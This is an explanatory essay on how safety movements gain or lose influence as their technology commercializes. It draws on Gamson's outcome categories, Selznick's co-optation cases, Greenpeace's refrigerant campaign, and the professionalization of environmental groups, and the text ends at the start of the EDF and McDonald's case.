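# How safety-focused movements lose or keep influence as their technology commercializes

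## What safety movements want, and how their influence is measured

A safety movement consists of people and organizations that act together over years to make a technology or industry less dangerous. Some members work outside the industry, as campaigners, scientists or lawyers, and others work inside it, as engineers or managers. Safety movements have formed around cars, pesticides, food, nuclear power, genetic engineering and artificial intelligence. Some began when the technology earned little, and later had to deal with companies that had grown rich from it.

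Safety movements have varied widely in whether they got what they demanded. In the 1960s, American campaigners for car safety wanted seat belts in every new car. Federal rules required belts from 1968, and carmakers now fit them as standard. In the early 2000s, the ETC Group, a small Canadian organization that monitors new technologies, called for a halt to the commercial production of synthetic nanomaterials until governments had safety rules for them. These materials are engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre. No government declared a general halt. Companies put the materials into sunscreens, textiles and paints, and the demand dropped out of policy discussion.

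Sociologists have tried for about fifty years to explain differences of this kind. Most of their evidence comes from movements that confronted a government or an employer, so their measures need some adjustment to fit movements that confront an industry.

### What commercialization changes

An incumbent is an established company or agency with the power to set terms in its field. General Motors was one in the American car market of the 1960s. Sociologists call the groups that contest those terms challengers. The two can be hard to tell apart because some movements enter the market themselves. *Good Corp, Bad Corp, and the Rise of B Corps* (Kim and Schifeling, 2022) describes movements that challenge incumbents by introducing new products and new forms of company.

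A technology commercializes when it comes to depend on paying customers and on investors who expect a return. Before then, the field often needs the people who worry about it, because they may be among the few who understand the technology and because their approval makes the field look responsible to governments and possible recruits. Once revenue arrives, companies can hire their own experts, lobbyists and lawyers, so they still welcome the movement's goodwill but can manage without it. They also have more staff whose salaries depend on the product. And they have competitors, so a company that delays a launch to run more tests may lose customers to one that does not, and will have to explain the delay to its investors.

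Commercialization can also help a safety movement. A company with customers has a reputation to protect and assets it could lose in court, and legislators take more interest in a large industry than in a small one. Whether commercialization weakens a movement on balance therefore has to be determined case by case, which requires a way to measure influence.

### Gamson's two measures of success

The American sociologist William Gamson introduced the standard measures of a movement's influence in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He wanted to test the pluralist view that the American political system is open to any group that organizes and presses its case. As Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*, Gamson sorted the possible results of a challenge into two clusters. A group wins acceptance when an opponent comes to treat it as a "valid spokesman for a legitimate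 set of interests". It wins new advantages when the people it represents get some of what it demanded, during the challenge or afterward. A group can win both, either one, or neither, so there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Acceptance | New advantages | Groups in Gamson's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full response | Yes | Yes | 20 |
| Co-optation | Yes | No | 5 |
| Preemption | No | Yes | 6 |
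| Collapse | No | No | 22 |

The Steel Workers' Organizing Committee, one of the groups in the sample, won a full response in 1937, when U.S. Steel recognized the union, raised wages and agreed to a forty-hour week. The Anarcho-Communists, also in the sample, wanted to abolish the state. Their outcome counts as collapse because they won neither recognition nor concessions.

The Townsend Plan, a movement founded in California in 1934, is an example of preemption. It demanded a generous monthly pension for older Americans. Congress never adopted the plan, and President Roosevelt's officials kept their distance from the movement. But in 1935, amid extensive campaigning for pensions, Congress passed the Social Security Act, which gave older people different pensions from the ones the movement had asked for. Amenta and Elliott note that one of the Act's two old-age programmes paid benefits immediately.

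Access Now, a digital-rights organization, is a recent example from AI of acceptance without new advantages. It belonged to the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded in 2016 to discuss good practice with outside groups. It left in 2020, complaining that membership had not changed the companies' attitudes. Gamson calls any group in this position co-opted. Most theories of co-optation add the condition that access softens the group's opposition, and Access Now left before that could happen.

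### What the study found

Gamson studied 53 American "challenging groups" active between 1800 and 1945. Fuller reports that Gamson drew them at random from several hundred. About 49% won most or all of the new advantages they sought. Tilly's *From Mobilization to Revolution* (1978) reports that 80% of the groups that gained some acceptance also gained new advantages, compared with 21% of those that gained no acceptance. The table shows the only division of the 53 groups that fits all three percentages.

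Co-optation, the outcome that radicals in most movements warn against, was thus the rarest of the four. This offers safety movements limited reassurance because, as critics of the study pointed out, trade unions made up a large share of the sample. When an employer recognizes a union, bargaining over wages usually follows, so acceptance leads to advantages almost automatically. An environmental group that a chemical company invites onto an advisory panel has no comparable process for turning acceptance into advantages.

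Gamson mainly wanted to know what the groups had done to bring about their results. The successful ones tended to press a single demand and to leave existing power-holders in place. They were relatively large and bureaucratic, with centralized authority and few internal splits, and they offered their members selective incentives, meaning benefits that only participants receive. In these ways they resembled respectable pressure groups, but groups that used violence or other "constraints" (tactics that impose costs on an opponent, such as strikes and boycotts) also did better than groups that did not. Tilly concluded that organization helps, but that "it is not so true that patience and moderation pay".

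Readers made too much of the finding on violence, as Gamson complained in Williams, Gamson and Tilly (1981), *Three Perspectives on Three Books*. Fewer than 30% of the groups, so at most fifteen, had any violent interactions, and violence was a central strategy for only one or two. Groups that fought had a slightly better success rate than average, while groups that were attacked and didn't fight back all failed. Gamson thought groups turned to force when they were already confident and gaining ground, which would make violence more a symptom of success than a cause. The same doubt applies to milder disruption, since a boycott by a strong movement may look effective because the movement was strong.

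### How much depended on the times

Gamson published the full data, and other sociologists reanalysed them within a few years. Their main criticism was that he had compared only two variables at a time, which cannot show whether bureaucracy, for example, helps a group succeed or merely accompanies modest demands. Steedly and Foley (1979) analysed many variables together in *The success of protest groups*. The strongest predictor of success was not aiming to replace or destroy established groups, followed by the number of allies and the absence of factions. Violence added little to the prediction.

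Jack Goldstone's 1980 reanalysis was far more damaging. Goldstone first corrected what he saw as errors in how Gamson had defined groups and coded their outcomes. He then tested whether a group's organization or tactics affected when it succeeded, using a stochastic model, which assigns success a probability in each period. According to Giugni, he found that they had no effect and that success depended on broad national crises. On this view, even a well-run group can expect little success outside a crisis such as a war or a depression.

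Gamson replied, in Williams and colleagues, that Goldstone had a technician's concern with data analysis methods and had lost sight of the broad argument and the actual historical cases. This reply does not refute the criticism. The best attempt to settle the matter seems to be a 1992 study by Frey and two co-authors, which Giugni also describes. They analyzed Gamson's original sample, a version with Goldstone's changes and one with their own changes. Avoiding factions and not trying to displace opponents still helped groups win new advantages, though Frey and colleagues agreed with Goldstone that a good model must include circumstances as well as strategy.

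With 53 cases, many of them connected to one another, no statistical method will reveal much more than this. Still, a movement that wants an industry to change a product has better odds than one that wants the industry gone, which fits the contrast between seat belts and the nanomaterials moratorium. Researchers studying a single movement should also check what else happened in the year it won, because an accident, a scandal or a change of government may explain much of its success.

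### Victory over a target and lasting success

Later scholars doubted these measures. Amenta, Caren and colleagues (2010), in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements*, grant that Gamson's idea of success works for a movement with one clear goal, such as votes for women or a ban on alcohol. But it works badly for ambitious movements, which can win a great deal even if their programme is not adopted, as the Townsend Plan did. A movement can also do worse than fail if it provokes repression or a backlash, and its constituents may make gains that the movement did not cause.

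Amenta and colleagues prefer to ask whether a movement caused a collective benefit, meaning one from which non-participants cannot easily be excluded. This test suits safety movements, since a safer car protects drivers who have never heard of the campaign. They also divide lawmaking into four steps: getting an issue onto the agenda, writing the content of a law, passing it and implementing it. Protest has the most influence at the first step, but how secure the benefit is over the long run depends heavily on implementation, and the protests have often ended by then.

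The sociologists Jack Goldstone, who had reanalysed Gamson's data, and Bert Useem turned this worry into a distinction between victory and lasting success. In a victory, the movement's immediate target adopts a new policy, removes an official or deals with the challengers on new terms. Lasting success requires a favourable and stable realignment of everyone else with a stake, including possible allies, opponents, other authorities and the wider public. They call this whole set of actors the movement's field. Goldstone and Useem (2012) had already objected, in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, that describing only challengers and incumbents leaves out much of the history, values and social relationships involved.

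Their main evidence is a comparison of two student movements against racism in 2015. At Yale University, students' demands included a new name for Calhoun College, a residence that honoured a leading defender of slavery. The university's president refused in April 2016. After more protests and an open letter from about 400 faculty members, he appointed a committee to write principles for renaming any Yale building. A second panel applied the principles to Calhoun and unanimously recommended the change, and in February 2017 Yale renamed the college after the computer scientist Grace Hopper. Alumni and donors who had disliked the idea could accept a decision that followed from a rule. In the two years after the protests, the number of African American students in Yale's entering class rose by 27%.

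The students at the University of Missouri won faster. The university's president ignored them for weeks and then, by the students' account, treated them with contempt when they met. One student began a hunger strike, and the football team announced that it would not play until the president left office. Missing the next game alone would have cost the university a million dollars. The president and the campus chancellor resigned within days, and the governing board promised a diversity officer and compulsory training. But state legislators thought the university had capitulated, and the publicity put off applicants. Within two years the number of new students had fallen by a third, and the number of new African American students by 41%. State funding, which had been growing, fell by almost 20% by 2018. The university closed seven dormitories for a time and cut more than 400 jobs.

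Useem and Goldstone concede that the universities differed in other ways. Yale is rich and private, while Missouri depends on tuition fees and on a legislature that had long been hostile to it. They reply that such differences only confirm how much the field matters. This is fair up to a point, but it undercuts any lesson about tactics, because gentler students at Missouri might have faced the same legislature and won nothing. The argument is also somewhat circular, since it defines lasting success as a stable realignment and then finds that realignment makes success last. The distinction is more convincing as advice to look several years after the victory, and at people other than the target.

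### Five questions for any safety movement

Together these studies suggest five questions to ask about any safety movement whose technology has become a business.

1. What did the movement demand? A demand for a specific change to a product has a better record than a demand that would displace the industry. Without a clear statement of the original demand, nobody can tell later whether a company met it or substituted something easier.

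2. What did the industry need from the movement? It may have needed expertise, recruits, public trust or an end to a boycott. The answer can change with commercialization, and a movement's bargaining power changes with it.

3. What became binding? A binding commitment is one that someone other than the company can enforce and that the company cannot drop alone. A seat on a panel counts as acceptance, but it binds nobody.

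4. Who could enforce it? Useem and Goldstone point to the American civil rights laws of the 1960s. Judges and officials enforced the voting laws vigorously and the housing laws weakly, and residential segregation remains extreme in many cities. Enforcers need legal power, money and a reason to use them.

5. What remained when attention fell? Protest works best at the start, when an issue is new, and crises pass. The evidence to look for is what companies still do some years afterwards, when legislators and newspapers have moved on to other matters.

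## Co-optation: access in exchange for moderation

Co-optation means bringing challengers into an organization's decisions in a way that reduces their opposition without granting their main demands. This is narrower than Gamson's category, which doesn't require that access weaken the group's opposition. Access Now left the Partnership on AI, but other groups stay in such arrangements, often for good reasons, since insiders see plans early and can object before they are final. The risk is that a group gradually stops objecting.

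### The Tennessee Valley Authority

The American sociologist Philip Selznick wrote the classic account of co-optation, *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949). Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority in 1933 to build dams, sell cheap electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the South. Southern farm organizations distrusted large federal projects, partly because they wanted to protect racial segregation. The authority therefore adopted a "grass-roots" policy of working through the valley's existing institutions.

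Selznick found two quite different kinds of co-optation. In formal co-optation, an organization shares the appearance of power, or its burdens. Farmers joined county associations that helped to distribute the authority's fertilizer and run demonstration farms. The farmers took some public responsibility for the programme, but officials decided the policy. People in this position share "the responsibility for power rather than power itself", a phrase that the political scientist Markus Holdo quotes in *Participatory Spaces Under Urban Capitalism* (2024).

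In informal co-optation, an organisation shares real power with people who already have some. The authority left its farm programme largely to the state agricultural colleges and their county agents, who had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby dominated by better-off farmers. The colleges had farmers' trust and allies in Congress, and could have obstructed the whole project. The arrangement gave them a say in the authority's decisions, though nobody announced it.

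Their influence changed the authority's policy. It had planned to buy wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, but it cut the plan back because the farm interests opposed public ownership. It sided with the colleges against other federal agencies, including the Farm Security Administration, which lent money to poor tenant farmers. Colleges for Black students had almost no part in the programme. The authority got its dams and public electricity but gave up much of its ambition to reform southern agriculture.

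Holdo would not call this co-optation, because he follows Gamson in counting only acceptance without new advantages, and a group that receives real power has gained an advantage. He describes the informal version as sharing power only with a small group that has no significant effect on the elite's agenda. The Tennessee case does not fit that description well, because the farm colleges had a large effect. *Power Relations across Organizations and Fields*, a 2021 chapter on Selznick's concepts, presents co-optation as a way for leaders to invite cooperation while maintaining their entrenched power. Selznick's evidence suggests that the people an organization lets in can also change it, provided they bring something it cannot get elsewhere.

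This is limited comfort for safety movements, because the farm colleges were themselves incumbents with staff in every county. Few campaigners can offer or withhold anything comparable. The authority's early course also had other causes. *Power Plays*, a later historical reanalysis, stresses New Deal conflicts and "ruthless domination".

### How the courts took up community mediation

In mediation, a neutral third person helps people in a dispute reach their own agreement. A community mediation movement arose in the United States in the late 1970s, when activists set up neighbourhood centres where trained volunteers handled quarrels between neighbours, relatives, or landlords and tenants. The activists thought the courts were slow, expensive and unresponsive. According to *A Stage Model of Social Movement Co-optation* (Coy and Hedeen, 2005), they also valued social justice, empowerment and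 local control over how conflicts were handled. Theirs was not a safety movement, but it faced the same problem, because a powerful institution liked the service it offered. Coy and Hedeen divide the movement's next quarter-century into four stages, each with several steps.

The process starts with engagement, when each side wants something from the other. Judges complained that minor quarrels clogged their courts. Mediators needed disputes, and people rarely bring them in on their own. In 1978 the Justice Department funded experimental centres in Atlanta, Kansas City and Los Angeles, which took many of their cases from courts, police and prosecutors. The Community Boards in San Francisco, founded at about the same time, chose to do without court referrals.

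Next, the institution appropriates the movement's language and methods. Courts began to offer mediation themselves, sometimes with movement veterans as trainers or advisers, and valued it largely as a way to close cases sooner. Appropriation is easy to miss because no centre had to give anything up at this point. *How organizational research can avoid the pitfalls of a co-optation perspective* describes the same pattern at universities, where feminists have watched demands for deep changes in gender relations turn into specific policies and programmes that lack the original purpose.

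Assimilation follows, as the movement's people and goals merge with the institution's. Many mediation centres came to rely on courts for both referrals and money. *Community Mediation Programs* (McGillis, 1997), a report for the Justice Department, listed New York, Michigan and Massachusetts among the states where court-run programmes supported the centres. A court that pays for a service wants to know how many cases it handled and how many settled. Centres had less reason to find out whether a neighbourhood had become better at dealing with its own conflicts, which is also hard to measure.

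Finally, the institution regulates the practice it has adopted. Courts and legislatures set training hours and reporting rules for mediators, and some courts ordered litigants to try mediation before a trial, although the movement had thought of it as voluntary. The movement then has to adapt, resist or start again somewhere else. In the 1990s, mediation centres formed a national association, partly to defend the use of volunteers and access for people who could not pay.

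The model is most useful as an early warning, because a shared vocabulary and a first grant appear years before anyone feels defeated. It does not show how often co-optation runs to completion, because Coy and Hedeen built it from a single movement that went through most of the process. Finding out what stops co-optation early would require a sample that includes movements where it did stop.

### Greenpeace and Coca-Cola

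Courts had a use for mediators from the start, but companies often don't want to talk to campaigners until the campaigners make themselves hard to ignore. In a 2008 article on co-optation and corporate reform, the sociologist Alexa Trumpy examined how groups overcome this reluctance. In her account, a company co-opts challengers when it brings their interests into line with its own goals. A group can win access by threatening the company's reputation or by appearing to be a group managers can negotiate with. The second approach has a drawback, because it rewards the group for adopting the company's outlook.

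Trumpy's case was the dispute between Greenpeace and Coca-Cola over refrigerants. Hartman and Stafford (2006), in *Chilling with Greenpeace, From the Inside Out*, trace it back to Germany, where refrigerators then used chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The chemical industry wanted to replace them with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which don't destroy ozone but strongly warm the climate. Greenpeace Germany preferred a mixture of butane and propane that it called Greenfreeze. In 1992 it paid Foron, a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer, $17,000 to build ten prototypes, and then gathered more than 70,000 advance orders. By 1994 most German refrigerator makers had switched.

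Greenpeace Australia next entered Sydney's contest to design the athletes' village for the 2000 Olympics. Its anonymous entry competed against more than 100 designs, mostly from developers and architects, and reached the top five. The organizers then let Greenpeace help write the environmental guidelines for the Games. By 1998, however, only 100 of Coca-Cola's 1,800 cooling units at the site used the refrigerant Greenpeace wanted. After letters did not help, Greenpeace covered vending machines in June 2000 with posters of stranded polar bears and the slogan "Enjoy Climate Change" in Coca-Cola's own lettering.

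Coca-Cola partly gave way on 28 June. It kept its HFC coolers in Sydney, but promised to stop buying new HFC equipment by 2004 wherever a cost-efficient alternative existed, and to make its suppliers drop HFCs by the same year. Greenpeace congratulated the company and, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, kept pressing for a full phase-out. In 2004 Coca-Cola agreed to complete a full worldwide phase-out by 2015. Companies often become more receptive to a movement after a first concession.

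Greenpeace won a good part of what it wanted and never stopped protesting, so this was not co-optation. The access still had drawbacks. Campaigners at Greenpeace International at first saw the Foron deal as a corporate sellout. Greenpeace had also endorsed Foron's refrigerators without inspecting the factory, where it later found "every sort of environmental problem". Coca-Cola's pledges were voluntary, so Greenpeace could embarrass the company for missing a deadline but could not force it to meet one. Hartman and Stafford relied heavily on interviews with four architects of the campaign, who had reasons to describe it favorably, although Coca-Cola's press release confirms the concession.

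### Does access lead to co-optation?

Activists who oppose all talks with industry usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. To gain access to an organization, a group has to resemble it.
2. A group that resembles the organization comes to depend on it.
3. A dependent group moderates its demands.
4. Moderate demands relieve the pressure on the organization.

Resembling the professionals an organization already works with helps a group gain access. Greenpeace reached the Sydney organizers with an entry that readers could not distinguish from an architect's. But disruption can also gain access. When Thilo Bode, who ran Greenpeace International, spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2000, people there complained about the Greenpeace protesters outside. He answered, "If they were not there, I would not be here." Access depends on resemblance for groups that wait for an invitation,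 but not for groups that a company cannot ignore.

The step from resemblance to dependence is the weakest of the four. Mediation centres depended on the courts because the courts supplied their cases and much of their money, and a centre with shabby offices and radical volunteers would have depended on them just as much. In the Foron deal, by contrast, the campaigners paid the company. The test of dependence is whether a group could still pay its staff and do its work over the next year if the relationship ended.

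Dependence moderates an organization's demands, and the mediation centres are a fair example. This happens to powerful organizations too. The Tennessee Valley Authority depended more on the farm colleges than they did on it, and it dropped its plans.

When a group moderates its demands, the pressure on a company falls if that group is the only one the company fears, but it may not fall if others keep pressing from outside. A modest demand can be more dangerous to a company than a sweeping one because it is harder to dismiss. Greenpeace asked Coca-Cola to change its coolers, and refusing made the company look petty as well as polluting.

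The argument describes a real route to co-optation, but each step can fail. If each step held in 70% of cases, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold in about 25%. The 70% figure is invented, and the steps are probably not independent. Still, of the 25 groups in Gamson's sample that won acceptance, only five failed to win new advantages.

### When an incumbent needs an independent critic

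The argument also assumes that an incumbent would always co-opt its critics if it could. Holdo (2019) disputes this in *Cooptation and non-cooptation*. He doubts that people really calculate their own advantage, but he reasons as if everyone did in order to convince readers who believe they do.

Suppressing a movement can provoke more protest, and giving in can make leaders look weak and invite further demands. Co-opting the critics avoids both risks, but it also destroys their credibility, which the incumbent sometimes needs. Tamarod, an Egyptian youth movement, supported the coup in which the army removed the elected president, Mohamed Morsi. It later applauded when the new regime banned the April 6 Youth Movement, which had helped start the 2011 uprising. The army was rid of a potential opponent, but its ally had lost the credibility it once had with democrats.

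Holdo therefore expects incumbents to prefer what he calls conditional cooperation when the movement's aims overlap with their own, or when the public trusts incumbents so little that they can achieve nothing without outside help. In conditional cooperation, each side respects the other's independence and gets something in return for taking part. In *Non-Cooptation as Strategy*, Holdo and Bengtsson call much the same arrangement "mutually assured autonomy".

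Holdo's example of overlapping aims is President Lyndon Johnson's dealings with Martin Luther King Jr. In 1964 Johnson won 94% of the Black vote but lost five southern states, and King pointed out to him that fewer than 40% of Black residents had registered to vote in each of them. In a phone call in January 1965, Johnson urged King to find the most ridiculous case of discrimination against Black voters and publicize it repeatedly. King did not mention that he was about to begin street protests in Selma, Alabama, which Johnson would not have welcomed. Fifty years later John Lewis, one of the movement's leaders, recalled Johnson's message as "make me do it", though hindsight may have shaped the wording. King's later campaign against Johnson's war in Vietnam is better evidence, because it shows that he kept some independence.

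The other example is from Rosario, Argentina. After the financial crisis of 2001, when protests forced the country's president to resign, the mayor let residents decide how to spend part of the city budget. Holdo argues that city leaders came to understand that the residents' councillors could restore some trust only if their neighbours believed they served their communities while working with the government. He also grants that such schemes, known as participatory budgets, have often led to co-optation elsewhere.

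Holdo's argument succeeds as an objection to the claim that access always corrupts, but it is a weaker guide to what a movement should expect from a company. Holdo offers his cases as illustrations and did not select them to test the theory. The theory also gives a company more reason to preserve a group's appearance of independence than its actual independence, because in his account co-optation undermines a group once the public sees that it is no longer independent. A company would do best with a critic whose reputation was intact but whose demands had quietly shrunk, and would have no reason under this theory not to look for one.

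Commercialization also affects the bargain. Like the mayor of Rosario, a young company needs trusted people to vouch for its behavior. That need tends to shrink as revenue grows, though an accident can revive it. A movement that relies on conditional cooperation should therefore try to make the company's offers binding while the company still wants its approval.

### A test for co-optation

Activists tend to use the word "co-opted" as an accusation, which makes it hard to apply calmly. *The Inner Struggle* (2025) argues that moral judgements are built into how activists experience co-optation, because they want to act like the people they hope to be. But both co-opted and effective groups can include honest and cynical activists, so a usable test should examine a group's demands and results, not its members' character.

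Three outcomes are easy to confuse. In all of them a group gains access and then becomes less hostile.

| Outcome | Did the organization deliver on the main demand? | Why did the group soften? |
|---|---|---|
| Co-optation | No | It had something to lose: money, status, contacts or the access itself |
| Fair compromise | Yes, in substantial part | It had received something in return |
| Sincere change of mind | Not necessarily | It had met evidence that also persuades people with nothing to lose |

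To fill in the middle column, an observer needs a written record of the group's demands from before the access began, because groups revise their aims and people who stay in talks for years may forget how much they once wanted. The observer also has to check what the organization did, not just what it announced. Balsiger (2014), in *Managing Protest*, lists six ways in which companies respond to campaigns: avoidance, acquiescence, compromise, sidestepping, confrontation and prevention. A company that sidesteps a demand may make a generous gesture on another subject, which can pass for a compromise if nobody has kept the original list of demands.

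The last column is harder to fill in because it requires identifying a cause. A good approach is to compare people who had access with similar people who did not. If activists outside the talks read the same evidence and also softened, access probably wasn't the reason. If only the insiders softened, two innocent explanations still need to be ruled out. Companies tend to invite people who are already moderate, so the group's position before the invitation matters. Insiders may also have learned something true that outsiders cannot see, such as unpublished test results. In that case, they should be able to say what would change their minds back, and they should press the company to publish what convinced them. If they never ask for its release, outsiders have little reason to believe them.

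Another sign is whether the group still opposes the organization when the two disagree. While Greenpeace was working with Unilever on refrigerants, it also protested the company's use of genetically modified ingredients. King broke with Johnson over Vietnam. Occasional criticism on minor points is weak evidence of independence, because a company can easily tolerate it.

Community mediation is a hard case for this test because its supporters did not all want the same thing. In *Ideological Production*, Harrington and Merry identify three competing visions within the movement: delivering a dispute-resolution service, transforming society, and helping individuals grow. People who mainly wanted a good service got one, with public money and far more cases than volunteers could have found alone. For them, the courts' adoption of mediation was close to a complete success. Those who wanted neighbourhoods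 to take power back from the legal system got very little, and many of their centres now worked for that system. Coy and Hedeen write of "various degrees of co-optation", which seems right, but the degree depends on whose demands one treats as the movement's.

It is unclear whether the courts' money and referrals caused the centres to move away from the aims of the people who wanted to transform society. Those aims might have faded anyway, in a decade when many radical projects lost members. To find out, a researcher would need the founding statements of a few dozen centres, the share of each centre's income and cases that came from courts each year, and a record of its other work, such as training residents or organizing tenants. If that other work shrank soon after court funding arrived, but survived in similar centres that refused the funding, co-optation would be the best explanation.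 If it shrank everywhere at about the same rate, the courts merely took over a movement that was already giving up its larger aims. The comparison would have to include centres that refused court money and closed, since leaving them out would make independence look safer than it was.

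## Institutionalization: environmental groups become professional organizations

Institutionalization is the change from an informal movement to permanent organizations, routines and rules. Groups of volunteers acquire a payroll, a legal department and an annual budget. The mediation centres institutionalized while the courts were co-opting them, so the two processes are easy to confuse. Co-optation requires an outside organization, but a movement can institutionalize on its own members' money and may fight harder afterwards.

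The American climate movement now contains groups at every stage of professionalization. Brookings (2024) contrasts the "big greens", which have boards, budgets and offices in Washington, with small local groups and loose networks that meet on TikTok. Whether the big greens lost something as they grew is an old question, and the best-known answer came from a study of a political party.

### The iron law and its critics

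In *Political Parties* (1911), the German-born sociologist Robert Michels focused on the German Social Democratic Party because a party devoted to equality should have resisted rule by a few better than any other organization. He concluded that it had not. A mass party cannot decide everything at meetings, so it hires officials. The officials run the newspapers, control the funds and learn how parliament works, and members with jobs and little spare time come to rely on them. The officials also grow cautious, because they would lose their salaries and status if the state banned the party. Michels called this tendency toward rule by a few the iron law of oligarchy.

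The last step is goal displacement, in which an organization replaces its original aim with its own survival or an easier aim. In August 1914 the party's deputies, who had campaigned against war for years, voted to fund the war. They feared that the party would be banned, but many also believed that Russia was about to invade, so the vote is weaker support for Michels than it looks.

The main objection to the iron law is that organizations often become conservative but don't have to. Mayer Zald and Roberta Ash (later Garner) made this argument in a 1966 article. It grew out of an exam answer that Ash, then Zald's graduate student, wrote in 1963 for a seminar on social movements (Garner and Zald, 2012, *Now We Are Almost Fifty!*). They argued that an organization also responds to public feeling, rival groups and its own success or failure. It may split, merge, disappear, become more radical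 or become more democratic.

The Townsend Plan, a pension movement, developed as Michels would have predicted. It lost its purpose after Congress passed the Social Security Act, and its clubs turned to social evenings and selling vitamins. The March of Dimes, an American charity that had raised money to fight polio, also stayed open once there was a vaccine, but it took up useful work on birth defects. *The causes and consequences of formalization and professionalization*, a dissertation on American advocacy groups between 1960 and 2009, describes Michels's iron law as more of an "aluminum law" in its sample.

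### What professional staff change

In a 1988 study, the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg examined how paid staff affected thirteen abortion rights organizations. She found that the people who start such groups are rarely the ones who keep them running. Founders tend to improvise, while professionals, who make a career of movement work, bring in membership lists, voting rules and a governing structure. According to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of University of Wisconsin lecture notes, she reported that the groups became more stable in bad times and formed coalitions more easily, but shifted towards conventional tactics such as lobbying.

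The later history of the abortion rights movement shows that tradeoff over a longer period. According to Staggenborg's *Movement and Countermovement Mobilization in the US Abortion Conflict*, the movement had no strong organizations before 1973. It had doctors, lawyers, clergy who referred women to abortion providers, and a feminist collective in Chicago that performed abortions itself. Then the Supreme Court legalized abortion nationwide in *Roe v. Wade*, which gave supporters less reason to act and opponents far more. NARAL, the leading national abortion rights group, became more professional in these years, which helped it survive and keep lobbying and going to court. The constitutional right to abortion lasted 49 years, until the Court overturned *Roe* in 2022.

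An opinion piece, Rewire News Group's *The Abortion Rights Movement Can’t Afford Amnesia*, blames nonprofits such as NARAL for reducing activists to donors and voters. *Organizational Dominance and its Consequences* (2012) offers some support for this, associating professionalization with fewer new tactics but also with survival. Volunteers were still active in later years, however. More than a million people joined a march for reproductive rights in 2004, and in 2023 campaigners in Ohio visited 200,000 homes and won protection for abortion in the state constitution. It is hard to say whether a less professional movement would have kept *Roe* longer, since the decision to overturn it depended heavily on who sat on the Court.

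Kleidman (1994), in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations*, compared three American peace campaigns between 1936 and 1986 and found that in each one professionals discouraged some kinds of volunteering, replaced others and made others possible. Andrews and Edwards (2011) found that local environmental groups with both professionals and volunteers reported more success at mobilizing people than groups with only one or the other. The groups rated themselves, but the result makes sense because someone has to train volunteers and keep track of them.

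### Disruption or organization

In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward argued that organizers were doing harm. Poor people have little money and few lobbyists, they argued, so their power lies in refusing to cooperate, such as by stopping work, withholding rent or overwhelming a welfare office. Chances to do this are rare because they arise when a crisis has divided the people in charge, and organizers waste them by spending those months signing up members. The new organization then needs money and contacts, which elites supply while they are frightened and withdraw once the unrest ends.

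Piven and Cloward drew their evidence from four American movements. Factory workers in the 1930s forced concessions through strikes that often began before unions called them. In the 1960s, activists founded the National Welfare Rights Organization, which put much of its effort into recruiting members. It never enrolled more than a small fraction of the people on welfare and had collapsed by 1975. The number of families receiving the main welfare benefit roughly quadrupled between 1960 and the early 1970s. Piven and Cloward credited this growth to urban unrest and a surge in individual claims. The effects of these are difficult to separate from those of other causes, such as court rulings that struck down eligibility restrictions.

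Defenders of organization can cite Gamson's finding that bureaucratic groups won more often, and the civil rights movement, in which organizations carried out much of the disruption. Kleidman cites research on small institutions such as the Highlander Folk School, which trained local leaders in nonviolent protest before the large protests began. He also reviews studies in which paid staff kept a cause alive through years when few people would march for it.

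The best test of the claim about money is a 1986 study by Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert, who matched newspaper records of Black protest with records of outside funding. Protest rose first and funding followed, mostly to moderate groups. The funding declined after 1973, when disruption had already subsided. Piven and Cloward were therefore right about when elites give money, but their claim that organization ended the protest has less support. According to the University of Wisconsin notes, the funding did not seem to draw the movement away from its more militant agenda, and some donors knowingly supported militants.

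Piven and Cloward wrote about people whose only resource was disruption, but safety movements are usually in a different position. Cars and pesticides need safety rules that are revised every few years, and someone has to read the technical documents each time. A movement may need disruption to get a rule in the first place, but if it can do nothing else, it will lose many of the later disputes over revisions to the industry's lawyers.

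### American environmental groups since 1970

American environmental groups hired experts to read technical and legal documents. In 1967 a few scientists and a lawyer on Long Island founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), after going to court to stop local spraying of the insecticide DDT. Lawyers founded the Natural Resources Defense Council in 1970 with a grant from the Ford Foundation. Robert Mitchell, Angela Mertig and Riley Dunlap found that the major groups together had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969 and 88 by 1985. The government banned most uses of DDT in 1972, and Congress passed strict air and water laws around the same time.

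Much of that progress came while the groups were still small and public feeling was strong. The professional staff proved their worth in the 1980s, when President Reagan's administration tried to loosen environmental rules, including the limit on lead in petrol. Ellen Silbergeld, a toxicologist then at EDF, joined health experts in arguing against the change. The Environmental Protection Agency kept the limit, and in 1985 it ordered a cut of about 90% in the lead that refiners could add. New medical research and the agency's own cost-benefit analysis were much of the reason, so the groups deserve only part of the credit. Still, the dispute was about blood tests and refinery costs, and the movement needed people with the expertise to take part.

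The groups' choice of which dangers to work on was more open to criticism. In 1990 two organizations from poor and largely non-white communities wrote to the "Group of Ten", the biggest national environmental organizations. The Gulf Coast Tenant Leadership Development Project wrote in January, and the SouthWest Organizing Project, based in New Mexico, followed in March with a letter signed by more than a hundred people. The signatories accused the national groups of making decisions about their communities without consulting them, taking money from polluters, and employing hardly any people of colour. They wanted people of colour to make up 35 to 40% of the groups' staff.

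Several of the groups promised to change and started recruitment programmes. In 2014 the sociologist Dorceta Taylor surveyed environmental nonprofits, government agencies and foundations, and found that people of colour still held no more than about 16% of positions. The letter writers had won acceptance, in Gamson's sense, but only a small part of what they demanded.

Most of the large groups had never made landfills and chemical plants in poor districts a central concern, so this was not quite goal displacement. They raised much of their money by mail from well-off members who cared about wilderness and wildlife. A group with such members can grow larger and more expert each year without ever hearing from people who live beside a chemical plant.

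### EDF and McDonald's

In the late 1980s, McDonald's sold its hamburgers in polystyrene foam boxes. The Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, a grassroots network founded by Lois Gibbs, ran a "McToxics" campaign against the boxes, and schoolchildren mailed them back to the company. Fred Krupp, EDF's director, offered to help McDonald's reduce its waste. In August 1990, EDF and McDonald's signed an agreement to set up a joint task force.

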